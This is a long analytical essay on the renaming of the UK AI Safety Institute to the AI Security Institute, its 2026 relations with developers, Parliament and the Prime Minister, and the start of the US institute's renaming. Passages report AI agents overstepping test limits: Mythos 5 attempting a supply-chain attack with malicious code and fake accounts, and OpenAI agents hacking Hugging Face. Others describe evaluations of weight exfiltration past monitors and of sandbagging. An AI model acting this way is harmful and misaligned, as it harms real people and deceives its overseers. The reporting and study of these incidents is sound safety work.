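Labour won the general election of July 2024 and kept both the institute and its name. That November the director, Oliver Ilott, and the chief technology officer, Jade Leung, marked the institute's first anniversary with *Our First Year*, which gave its mission as equipping governments with "an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI systems". *Our First Year* used "safety" throughout and reported that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing.

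In January 2025, the British government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for economic growth through AI. That same month, Donald Trump returned to the White House and revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Governments, companies and researchers met in Paris on 10 and 11 February for the AI Action Summit, the successor to the Bletchley meeting. JD Vance, the American Vice President, told them that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety".

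The summit produced a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the American think tank CSIS, counts 61 countries and regional blocs that signed it. Britain and the United States did not, for what CSIS reports were very different reasons. The Americans reportedly disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity. The British complained that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided the harder questions about national security. Downing Street summed up its position as "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025).

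Some observers doubted the British explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was hard to find anything in the declaration that the government disagreed with. But Downing Street had at least publicly put "security" at the centre of its AI policy three days before the institute was renamed, so the new name fitted the government's existing position.

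On 13 February Axios (2025), citing unnamed sources, reported the new name and quoted a statement from Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, that AI was something "to supercharge, not suppress". Kyle announced the name the next day at the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of defence ministers, diplomats and intelligence officials. The government had just attended a summit full of AI companies and researchers, where it could have announced the name instead.

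### Four official texts

The government explained the new name four times in ten days. On 14 February it issued a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, and Kyle gave a longer explanation in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. On 24 February he made a written statement to Parliament, which the Lords received under the title *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025). The same day he wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee that scrutinizes his department (Kyle, 2025).

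All four texts name chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud or other crime, and child sexual abuse. They differ on almost everything else.

| | Loss of human control | Bias and free speech | Has the work changed? | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government press release, 14 February | No mention | The institute "will not focus" on them | It "won't change", but has a "renewed focus" | British press and public |
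| Kyle's Munich speech, 14 February | "Catastrophic" | Staff are not looking into speech or deciding what counts as bias | The new name matches what most people would expect | Allied security officials and AI companies |
| UK Parliament written statement, 24 February | Risks may come "from the models themselves" | The work "doesn't centre on" them; others in the department cover them | These are the priorities staff have "always focussed on" | Members of both Houses |
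| Kyle's letter, 24 February | Risks may come from the models themselves | The institute "will not focus" on them; others in the department do | The new name "better reflects" its focus | The committee that scrutinizes the department |

The speech and the press release differed most strikingly on loss of control. In Munich, Kyle said that losing oversight of advanced AI "must be avoided at all costs", and he listed the ways AI could undermine human control among the institute's research subjects. The press release did not mention the subject. David Meyer, a reporter for Fortune, had to work from the government's announcement on the evening before the speech. In *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) concluded that the institute no longer seemed concerned with AI "running amok". That was wrong, but a reasonable reading of the announcement. The government had given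 its strongest reassurance on loss of control to defence officials, who had probably not asked for it, and had left it out of the text that most reporters would use.

Kyle also described the exclusion of bias in two different ways on the same day. He told Onwurah that the institute "will not focus" on bias, which suggests that some work was about to stop, but told Parliament as a whole that it had "always focussed on" other priorities, which suggests that nothing had stopped. His wording to Parliament was more careful, since work that doesn't centre on bias may still include some work on it.

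Free speech had not been one of the institute's priorities; the nearest subjects in the founding paper were disinformation and effects on democracy. Its exclusion seems to be a response to the suspicion, common among American conservatives, that a government "safety" body would police opinions. Kyle told the Munich audience that the institute's staff were scientists and "not politicians – nor should they be". Carpenter would call this an appeal to both moral and technical reputation, since it presented the staff as experts with no political agenda.

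Kyle also promised in Munich, and only there, that government testing was "not a barrier to market access" and "not a blocker to innovation". Companies could refuse to hand over unreleased models to the institute, so they would want this reassurance first. Members of Parliament didn't get it, and some of them might have preferred testing to be a barrier.

By 24 February the government also had an answer for critics. Meyer had asked it who would now watch for bias in AI, and had received no reply by the time he published. In both parliamentary texts, the government said the department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways of reducing discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, or methods for checking that organizations use AI responsibly. This moved the subject to people without the institute's access to unreleased models. A researcher looking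 for discrimination in a new model would probably have to wait until its public release.

### What came with the name

The main addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. One of the team's first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. In July, UKTN (2025) reported that the institute was still recruiting for its work on crime and had not yet decided what its interventions would look like.

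The government also announced that the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organization, to assess how far AI could help with "dual-use" science, knowledge that serves medicine or industry but also weapons. The press release describes the partnership in the future tense, but Kyle's letter to Onwurah said the two bodies were already collaborating closely. Kyle also listed the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, and the Laboratory for AI Security Research as partners.

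Kyle instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and said it would share the results with allies but could not discuss them publicly. The founding paper had already promised to consider open-source systems. The emphasis on foreign models was more topical, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had just surprised the industry and Kyle mentioned it near the start of his speech. Confidential results on a Chinese model would give an allied government a practical reason to value the British institute, regardless of its name.

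The press release paired all this with an agreement between Britain and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to explore how Claude could improve public services and help with scientific research. The government's new Sovereign AI unit, rather than the institute, arranged the agreement for Britain, and Meyer noted that neither side mentioned money. But the announcement included a statement from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company would continue to work closely with the renamed institute. His public support was useful, but the government was now seeking commercial help from a company whose models its institute tested, which gives outsiders a reason to ask how independent the tests are.

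### The work before and after

The claim that the institute had always had these priorities is wrong about bias, as its early publications show. In the 2023 launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, UK ministers gave the institute a remit covering "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. The founding paper listed four priorities for evaluation: dual-use capabilities, societal impacts, the safety and security of systems, and loss of control. Societal impacts included biased outputs and systemic discrimination.

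The institute then did some of this work. In a paper on its methods, the AI Safety Institute (2024) described an experiment on career advice. Researchers invented profiles of teenagers with various interests and personalities, and had a language model act as a friend recommending a career. They changed only the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%. The researchers wanted to test for bias that would cause measurable harm, in this case lower earnings. They also repeated an earlier study of stereotypes in AI-generated images with newer models, and found the stereotypes persisted.

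The institute's work on societal impacts was more than a side project. In his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) announced that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, would join as a research director to lead it. A year later, in the press release on the new name, Hogarth said that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security".

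Kyle's claim fairly describes the institute's published testing by 2024, but it is a poor description of what the previous government had asked the institute to do. According to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, the first results from testing models, published in May 2024, covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems. They did not cover bias. Three of the four founding priorities also fit under "security" if the word covers national security and AI systems that act against their users.

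The institute set out its plans under the new name in May 2025. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* has six areas of risk:

- cyber misuse
- dual-use science
- criminal misuse
- autonomous systems
- societal resilience
- human influence

Criminal misuse and societal resilience were new as separate areas. The addition of societal resilience is surprising because the institute had supposedly narrowed its focus to security. Its subjects include people relying too much on AI, disruption to the labour market, and instability in markets where many AI agents interact. The work on human influence covers persuasion, manipulation and emotional attachment to chatbots. The institute had kept much of its research on society but dropped bias as a topic. In 2024 researchers had studied whether AI career advice depended on a person's sex or their parents' jobs, while the new agenda includes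 a plan to study whether taking such advice affects people's wellbeing.

Work on loss of control grew more detailed. Researchers had built a set of 50 tasks to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet without help. One task tested whether it could smuggle out a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without another model noticing. They planned further tests for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on an evaluation to make its abilities look less dangerous. None of this requires a human adversary, and it would have fitted in an institute with "safety" in its name. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that in October 2025 a minister, answering a question from a member of the House of Lords about the institute's role, still listed risks from autonomous systems alongside cyber, chemical and biological risks and crime.

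Grants followed a similar pattern. Meyer found that, under its old name, the institute had invited proposals on AI that manipulates public opinion or reinforces social biases in transport and emergency services. The trade association techUK (2025) dates the first fund under the new name to March 2025. The fund offered researchers up to £200,000 each from a total of £5 million. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* lists the fund's subjects as protecting critical industries, preventing misuse, and keeping AI systems under human oversight and control.

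The institute also set up the Alignment Project, a separate fund for research on AI systems whose aims differ from those of the people using them. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* lets applicants work either on stopping a system from doing something dangerous even if it tries to, or on designing systems that do not try. A conventional security agency might pay for the first, because it resembles guarding against an untrustworthy employee. The second is a central problem of AI safety research, and an institute that had given up on safety would have little reason to fund it.

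### Money and staff

The institute's resources grew after the renaming, although the figures for different years aren't fully comparable. The £100 million in 2023 paid for the whole Taskforce, including work that later went back to the department. In the founding paper, the Conservative government promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money.

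In June 2025 the Labour government allocated the institute £240 million in the Spending Review, which set day-to-day budgets for three years and capital budgets for four. An even split would give the institute between £60 million and £80 million a year. The money came out of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The institute, which Sunak had founded to warn about AI, now got its funding from a plan to spread the use of AI. Kyle had already given a reason for this in Munich, where he said that businesses would use the technology only if they could trust it.

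Staff numbers rose too. Hogarth reported 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and hoped for 50 to 60 by the end of that year. The institute had more than 30 by May and, according to its website, over 100 technical staff in October 2026. The new name clearly didn't shrink the institute, but the totals don't show who left, or who might have applied to a safety institute but not to this one.

The institute's output grew with its staff. Ilott and Leung had counted 16 models tested in the first year. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) put the total at over 30 by December 2025. Its author, Adam Beaumont, who had become director a few months earlier, also listed a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants, published in *Science*. That month the institute released its first public survey of its results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which shows models completing apprentice-level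 hacking tasks about half the time, compared with just over 10% in early 2024. Such results give security officials a reason to pay attention, and the testing that produced them had begun under the old name.

### Who wanted the new name

Kyle took responsibility for the decision. "I am renaming our AI Safety Institute", he said in Munich, and he used nearly the same words to Parliament. None of the four texts describes the institute's leaders as proposing the name or helping to choose it. Hogarth endorsed it in the press release, but as a chair appointed by ministers he could hardly have objected there. Ministers announced the 2025 name first, whereas in September 2023 they had followed the Taskforce, which announced a new name in its own report.

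The leaders' earlier conduct doesn't show clearly whether they wanted the new name. By working with intelligence officials since 2023, they had cultivated the audience it would please. But three months before the change, Ilott and Leung still wrote of making the institute "a technical authority on AI safety", and they gave no public sign of wanting to drop the word "safety". They could have suggested the change privately, or a minister's advisers could equally have thought of it in January and told them afterwards.

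The timing counts against the simplest version of the command explanation, in which a new government removes its predecessor's label. Labour had been in power for seven months, had kept the name through the institute's first anniversary, and was planning to give the institute a basis in law. The more recent change of government was in Washington, where Trump had taken office 25 days before Kyle spoke. Meyer thought Britain was falling "into lockstep" with the new administration, and the evidence for American influence is fairly good: the refusal to sign in Paris, the denials about bias and free speech, the praise for American companies, and a venue full of allies. But there is no direct evidence that anyone in Washington asked for the change, and Kyle's long warning about loss of control was unlikely to please Vance. The British government also had its own reasons to make the change, since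 it wanted growth from AI and had already adopted "opportunity and security" as its slogan.

The task explanation accounts for less. The institute dropped bias from its remit and added crime, but it was still recruiting for its crime work five months after the announcement, and most of its other research carried on. Beaumont gave the task explanation some support in December, when he wrote that the institute had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit, reflected in our new name", whereas Kyle had told the public that the work wouldn't change. Beaumont had better evidence because he was running the institute, but he had not been there under the old name. Their accounts are compatible if the shift was mainly in what the institute would no longer take on.

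Reputation best explains the renaming. The institute's work stayed largely the same, but its new description suited security officials, American companies and a Treasury interested in growth, and its funding continued. A minister seems to have managed the reputation, partly for the institute and partly for his government's standing with its most important ally, which fits Carpenter's theory less well. These aims happened to coincide in February 2025. Unlike FEMA under Giuffrida, the institute also had something to offer its new audience. It could test unreleased models and give the results to people responsible for national security, and neither the police nor the armed forces had a comparable team.

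In November 2024, Labour was planning a law that might have protected the British institute's name, as statute had protected FEMA's. Without such a law, Kyle was able to change the name by announcing it in a speech. Parliament had still not passed one by the end of 2025.

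## How the British institute fared in 2026 with developers, Parliament and the Prime Minister

At the start of 2026, the British institute had a growing staff and a budget for several years, but no legal right to see developers' models. Developers had been voluntarily letting it test new models, but in September the American government asked two developers to stop.

### The September interruption

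Anthropic was the first to leave the institute out of pre-release testing, with a model called Mythos 5.1 that it released early that month. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the institute had never before missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Anthropic gave no reason. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) reported that the institute had recently caught an earlier version, Mythos 5, using fake identities during a test, but noted that Anthropic had not linked the two events.

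A better explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which handles cybersecurity policy for the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarizes what officials and companies said over the next day. A senior administration official told Politico that Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. The official said this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg. Anthropic had already said, when it announced Mythos 5.1, that only a set of American organizations could use the model and that it was working with the government to widen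 access.

Two days before Politico's story, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, called the request the institute's second blow in a month. The institute couldn't get Mythos 5.1 at all, but its testers could use the newer models like any other customer once they were on general sale. With those models, it mainly lost its head start and whatever special access the developers would have given it.

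The Trump administration then reversed itself. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. For Anthropic's models it probably lasted a month or more, because Mythos 5.1 had come out about two weeks before anyone reported the request.

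It is unclear who changed the administration's mind. President Trump met Andy Burnham, by then Britain's Prime Minister, at the United Nations on 22 September, before the story broke. On 9 October Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents, and The Straits Times treats the reversal as part of a general softening towards AI safety. If that reading is right, the institute benefited from a change in American policy that had little to do with its own standing.

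The official's stated reason for the request had nothing to do with the institute's competence or honesty either. Carpenter expects a good reputation to protect an agency, but it didn't in this case because the White House doesn't answer to British MPs. The developers' goodwill towards the institute also had little effect once their own government made a request. Stan notes that earlier in the year that government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, so the company had good reason to take a request seriously.

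The interruption is also a fair test of the 2025 name, which Kyle had announced to an audience of allied security officials. The Office of the National Cyber Director belongs to that audience, yet it ranked the British institute behind American agencies. It would probably have made the same request of an AI Safety Institute. There is no sign that the word "security" put off anyone in Washington, but it may have hurt slightly. It makes the institute sound like part of another state's security apparatus, which governments are used to keeping at a distance, whereas a "safety" institute can present its work as shared science on a problem that every country has.

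The day after the Telegraph's story, the institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), its view of the safeguards that developers most urgently needed. It wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and hoped to contribute to practices that could later inform formal standards. It also named the American center, under its newest name, as a fellow technical authority. Documents like this take weeks to write, so the timing may be a coincidence, but both points would have suited the companies and the government that had just interrupted the institute's access.

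### A test that reached real people

The incident in July could have done the institute more lasting harm, because it happened during the institute's own work. Staff were testing how well AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using tools, could solve a hacking challenge. They gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters to find out what the models could do for an attacker. According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorized action against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs, which covered several models.

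In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people's programs rely on. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute describes how the model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the software's maintainer into accepting it. The attack caused no real-world harm.

The institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, though the agents had been active before then. On 4 August, the institute published an account and a full technical report. It paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised three changes before it restarted them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring of tests while they ran, and a review of how it designed them. On 1 October, *Building a more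 secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute had made the changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its evaluations. For most of September, the institute was therefore missing new models and not running its riskiest hacking tests on the ones it had.

The institute's procedural reputation probably fared well, because it told the public about the incident within a week, set conditions for restarting and then reported on whether it had met them. British law doesn't require AI developers to report such incidents, but the institute acted as a careful legislator might want developers to act.

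Its technical reputation suffered more. The institute, which exists partly to find out whether models are dangerous, had connected some of them to the internet without adequate controls. This was especially awkward for an organization with "security" in its name. The institute discovered the problem from data leaving its systems, and the later promise of live monitoring suggests that nobody was watching the runs closely as they happened.

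On the other hand, the institute had run the test often enough to see behaviour that a smaller test could have missed. Ten runs in 122 is about 8%. If every run carried the same risk, the chance of seeing nothing wrong in 20 runs would be

(1 − 10/122)²⁰ ≈ 0.18,

or nearly one in five. The real risk must have varied between models, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why testers repeat the same task so many times.

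The institute also studied the incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran the model in simulated copies of the original test and examined its reasoning. As in July, Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated people who were part of the test, and gave invalid reasons. It frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

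An obvious objection to this method is that the targets in the copies really were simulated, so the model's conclusion was correct there, whereas in July it had been wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues respond by judging the model's reasons. If a model will accept a bad argument that nobody real is involved, it may accept the same argument when somebody is. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning shows that it suspects a simulation. This matters for every institute that tests models, because much of the bad behaviour it finds could otherwise be excused on the grounds that the model knew it was being tested.

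Anthropic did its own analysis and agreed that the behaviour was serious. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the company described severe overreach and dishonesty by its model. A developer that wanted to damage the institute could have blamed the test's design, since the institute had supplied the internet connection and removed the filters. Anthropic's public agreement in October and the White House's identical request to OpenAI make it less likely that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 in September to punish the institute.

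No human adversary was involved, and nobody told Mythos 5 to attack the project, so by the engineers' distinction between safety and security the incident was a safety failure. The institute investigated it as one and published the results under the heading of alignment.

### Praise from Parliament, without powers

MPs were much more worried about the companies than about the institute. On 4 September Chi Onwurah wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the new minister for AI, about another incident that July, in which OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether developers' voluntary commitments were still sufficient, but she didn't mention the institute's own incident, which had been public for a month. The institute's openness may have satisfied her, or the larger incident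 may have overshadowed the smaller one.

Onwurah also complained that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, had taken a senior lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. Her complaint concerned ARIA, but people who suspect that the government is too close to Anthropic may also suspect the institute, which relies on the cooperation of the companies it tests.

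Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, was asking ministers similar questions. Narayan (2026) replied to him on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Three weeks later the committee heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety. It then questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, partly about how they work with the institute, and finally heard from the institute and senior officials. Byrne said afterwards, in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), that officials had admitted the government still hadn't decided how or when to act.

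On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made up of 11 MPs from three parties, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee calls the institute "an internationally recognised centre of expertise" and its work "invaluable", and attributes its success to voluntary cooperation and access to talent. But it warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that a developer will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when the government's assessment of a model differs from the company's.

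The report identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Four of them concern things that the institute does now only by consent, or can't do at all:

- getting access to models
- checking companies' safety claims independently
- learning about incidents
- stopping a release

The others are definitions of acceptable risk, controls on how companies use models internally, evidence of safety before release, safeguards for models that nobody can recall once downloaded, liability for harm, and protection for whistleblowers.

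A legal right to see models would answer the committee's complaint about access, but it might not have prevented the September interruption. The committee notes that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could make early access a condition of selling a model in Britain. If the White House then told a company to refuse, the company would have to disobey one of the two governments, and might delay its British launch. Even so, a law would have given the institute something to bargain with. The two companies could quietly withdraw access because they had given it voluntarily, whereas under a law the American request would have become a dispute between governments.

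Legal powers could also change how developers treat the institute. Kyle had promised in Munich that testing would not block market access, and in October the institute similarly said that it did not want to impose requirements. Companies may share more with testers who can't punish them, for example by switching off filters or explaining how they trained a model. A regulator with a legal right to the model might get access to it without this extra help. The committee says that the institute isn't a regulator and that decisions about acceptable risk must rest with a government accountable to Parliament. Ministers could therefore give the powers to a different body and keep the institute as that body's technical adviser.

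In October, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose. Taylor credits it with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments but describes its path as delicate because calls for regulation are growing. MPs increasingly want someone to constrain the developers, who give the institute access partly because it does not constrain them.

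Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute has been highly effective. They cite the dozens of vulnerabilities it found in models before they went on sale, and its success in recruiting technical experts for less than private-sector pay. They advise it to depend less on early access to models. They say it could help British AI-testing firms by maintaining Inspect, its free testing software, and by helping to define what government buyers should require. It could also lead research on neglected subjects such as how to identify an AI agent and trace what it has done. They see Britain as a possible honest broker because it isn't one of the two AI superpowers.

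Diversifying in this way would protect the institute against another request from Washington, but it would also move it towards work that others can do. Carpenter argues that an agency's power depends on offering something unique. Private firms can test a product for a government buyer, but very few organizations get to test unreleased models from several competing developers. The institute's advice on standards is also more useful because its staff have seen the newest models. Without early access, it might keep its reputation for a year or two and then find its knowledge out of date.

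The praise in Parliament came from people interested in catastrophic and criminal risks. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concentrates instead on equality, privacy and people's ability to get redress. It says the government has focused on the growth benefits of AI while taking important steps on some risks, especially in national security, and criticises the lack of a single body to coordinate regulation. Its examples include systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. Ministers excluded bias from the institute's remit in 2025, and the committee's evidence suggests that dividing the subject among other bodies had not dealt with the problem.

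### The directors' letter

The institute had direct access to the Prime Minister for much of 2026, because Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and his AI adviser. On 23 September, the day before Politico's story, the government announced that she would step back from both full-time jobs for personal reasons. She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to a government AI taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford. Losing her daily work put the institute's technical reputation at risk, since that reputation depends heavily on who works there, but keeping her as vice-chair limited the damage. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), uses the phrase "AI safety and security" three times.

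On 29 November, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham. The next day he read parts of their letter aloud to the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the Prime Minister, and his office published the letter that afternoon. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the directors warned that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models" and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without any human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

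Burnham told the MPs that he wanted the day to start a new conversation about AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. He also said he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

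Burnham read the institute's warning to Parliament and announced policy on the same subject, which looks like what Carpenter calls bureaucratic autonomy, where elected officials follow an agency's lead. The timing makes this less certain, because the letter reached him the day before a scheduled hearing and a G20 agreement takes longer than a day to plan. His office also published its statement about ten minutes before it published the letter. Burnham had probably already decided what to say, and the directors may have written knowing that he would quote them. In that case he was borrowing the institute's authority to support his own policy. This still suggests the institute had some standing, since a prime minister would be unlikely to borrow the authority of a body that MPs distrusted.

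The directors were more cautious than Burnham, who quoted them. They gave evidence of a trend and said that its outcome was uncertain, while Burnham drew the conclusion about what governments should do. This protects the institute if recursive self-improvement doesn't happen, because the directors did not predict that it would.

Concern about losing control of AI had returned to the centre of government policy by then. The 2025 press release on the new name had left the subject out, but in November 2026 it was the headline of a statement from the Prime Minister's office. The institute had studied it all along, so the change was mostly in what ministers were willing to emphasize. The word "safety" had also returned, usually paired with "security", as in the subtitle of the Commons committee's report. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs, still gives the government's broad 2023 definition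 of the term. But the institute's early work on bias did not return in either the Leung announcement or the committee's ten gaps.

The name probably had little to do with the institute's standing in 2026. American officials cared which country the developers came from, MPs praised the institute's expertise, and Burnham quoted its findings on a subject that many people had thought the word "security" excluded. Events also explain much of its standing, since agents had hacked real organizations and companies had begun using AI to build AI. The best argument for the name is that it protected the institute in 2025, when "safety" was out of favour in Washington, and was vague enough for staff to continue their research on control until politicians wanted it. Nobody can check whether the institute would have lost money or staff in the meantime if it had still been called the AI Safety Institute.

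Burnham kept the word "security" in the institute's name, although the reorganisation of government departments gave him an easy chance to change it back. By September 2026 the minister for AI worked across the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, while the institute's website still placed it in the old Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute still can't compel companies to share their models, so developers can refuse. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that giving it that power would take legislation.

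## How the US Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025

The American institute was not established by law either, and Biden, the president who had created it, left office in January 2025. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order on AI didn't close the institute. But much of NIST's new work on AI came from that order.

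The institute was about a year old and had little reputation of its own, so it relied on that of its parent agency, NIST. NIST began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and got its present name in 1988. Five scientists have won Nobel prizes for work there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024), and its engineers investigated why the World Trade Center towers collapsed. Mike Rounds, a Republican who helped lead the Senate's AI caucus, thought NIST might be one of the more efficient ways to give the whole government technical help with AI. Trade groups representing Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and dozens of other companies were lobbying Congress to fund the institute and make it permanent.

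Dean Ball, then a researcher at George Mason University, wrote in November 2024 that many Republicans had come to see the AI safety movement as a progressive cause or as another attempt at censorship by big technology companies. But he expected a Republican administration to allow serious work on major AI risks, and he told Bloomberg Government that NIST had many supporters in both parties. If he was right, the word "safety" in the institute's name was a bigger liability than its work.

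Some members of Congress had already tried to change the institute's name. A bipartisan bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, to establish a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability" cleared a House committee in 2024, Axios reported. In February 2025 he said he would reintroduce it. The bill would have removed "safety" from the name and given the institute the statutory basis it lacked. The idea of dropping the word therefore predated the second Trump administration, and some of the people who favoured it wanted the institute to last.

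### From the Paris summit to the March layoffs

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in early February. She had overseen the agreements that let it test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). In her farewell post, she wrote that no other group in the US government could match the institute's technical skill. NIST's director had left at the start of the year, so neither body had a permanent leader to defend it or suggest a new name.

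That same week, the administration cancelled the institute's trip to the AI summit in Paris. Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported that the administration had dropped plans to send anyone from the Commerce Department or the Department of Homeland Security. The institute's staff may have been excluded only because the institute was part of the Commerce Department. The White House did send two officials from its own science office, so it wasn't avoiding technical people altogether.

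A more serious threat came on 19 February, when NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, according to Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025), which described the institute as "gutted". The cuts applied to probationary employees, who are usually in their first year and have less protection against dismissal. Most of the institute's staff were probationary because the institute was new. DOGE, the cost-cutting group associated with Elon Musk, was targeting such employees across the government, and Axios (2025) couldn't tell whether the institute's subject had attracted attention or its staff were just the easiest to fire.

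The institute's defenders chose arguments that might persuade the new administration. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the cuts "a gift to China". Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy said the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks. A week earlier, his group had criticized Britain for reducing safety to security. Meyer quotes both men, whose language is close to what the Commerce Department would use in June.

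In the end, NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees on 3 March, about 15% of the number Axios had reported. According to Axios (2025), 42 of them worked on the CHIPS Act, Biden's programme of subsidies for semiconductor factories, and none of the 73 were technical staff. The institute's researchers therefore seem to have kept their jobs while it still had "safety" in its name.

The wording of its research agreements changed at about the same time. The institute worked with universities and companies through a consortium. Members signed a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract between a federal laboratory and its partners. In early March, NIST sent them a revised version. Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* reported that it included instructions for researchers to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI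 fairness" from their objectives. In the previous version, NIST had encouraged them to find and fix models that discriminate by gender, race, age or economic position.

Biometric Update, a trade publication, presents the change as NIST's response to an order Trump had signed in January against "ideological bias" in AI. This is not NIST's own account, but if it is accurate, the change was substantive because it withdrew an invitation to do a particular kind of research. It was also the sort of quiet administrative change that did the most damage at FEMA. NIST's managers might have acted on instructions, or they might have been trying to make the institute less of a target during the layoffs. The consortium kept "safety" in its name until 2026, when NIST removed it.

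### A draft name with "safety" in it

On 29 May, two sources told Axios that the administration would rename the institute the "Center for AI Safety and Leadership" within days. According to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*, one source had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before, including work with other countries.

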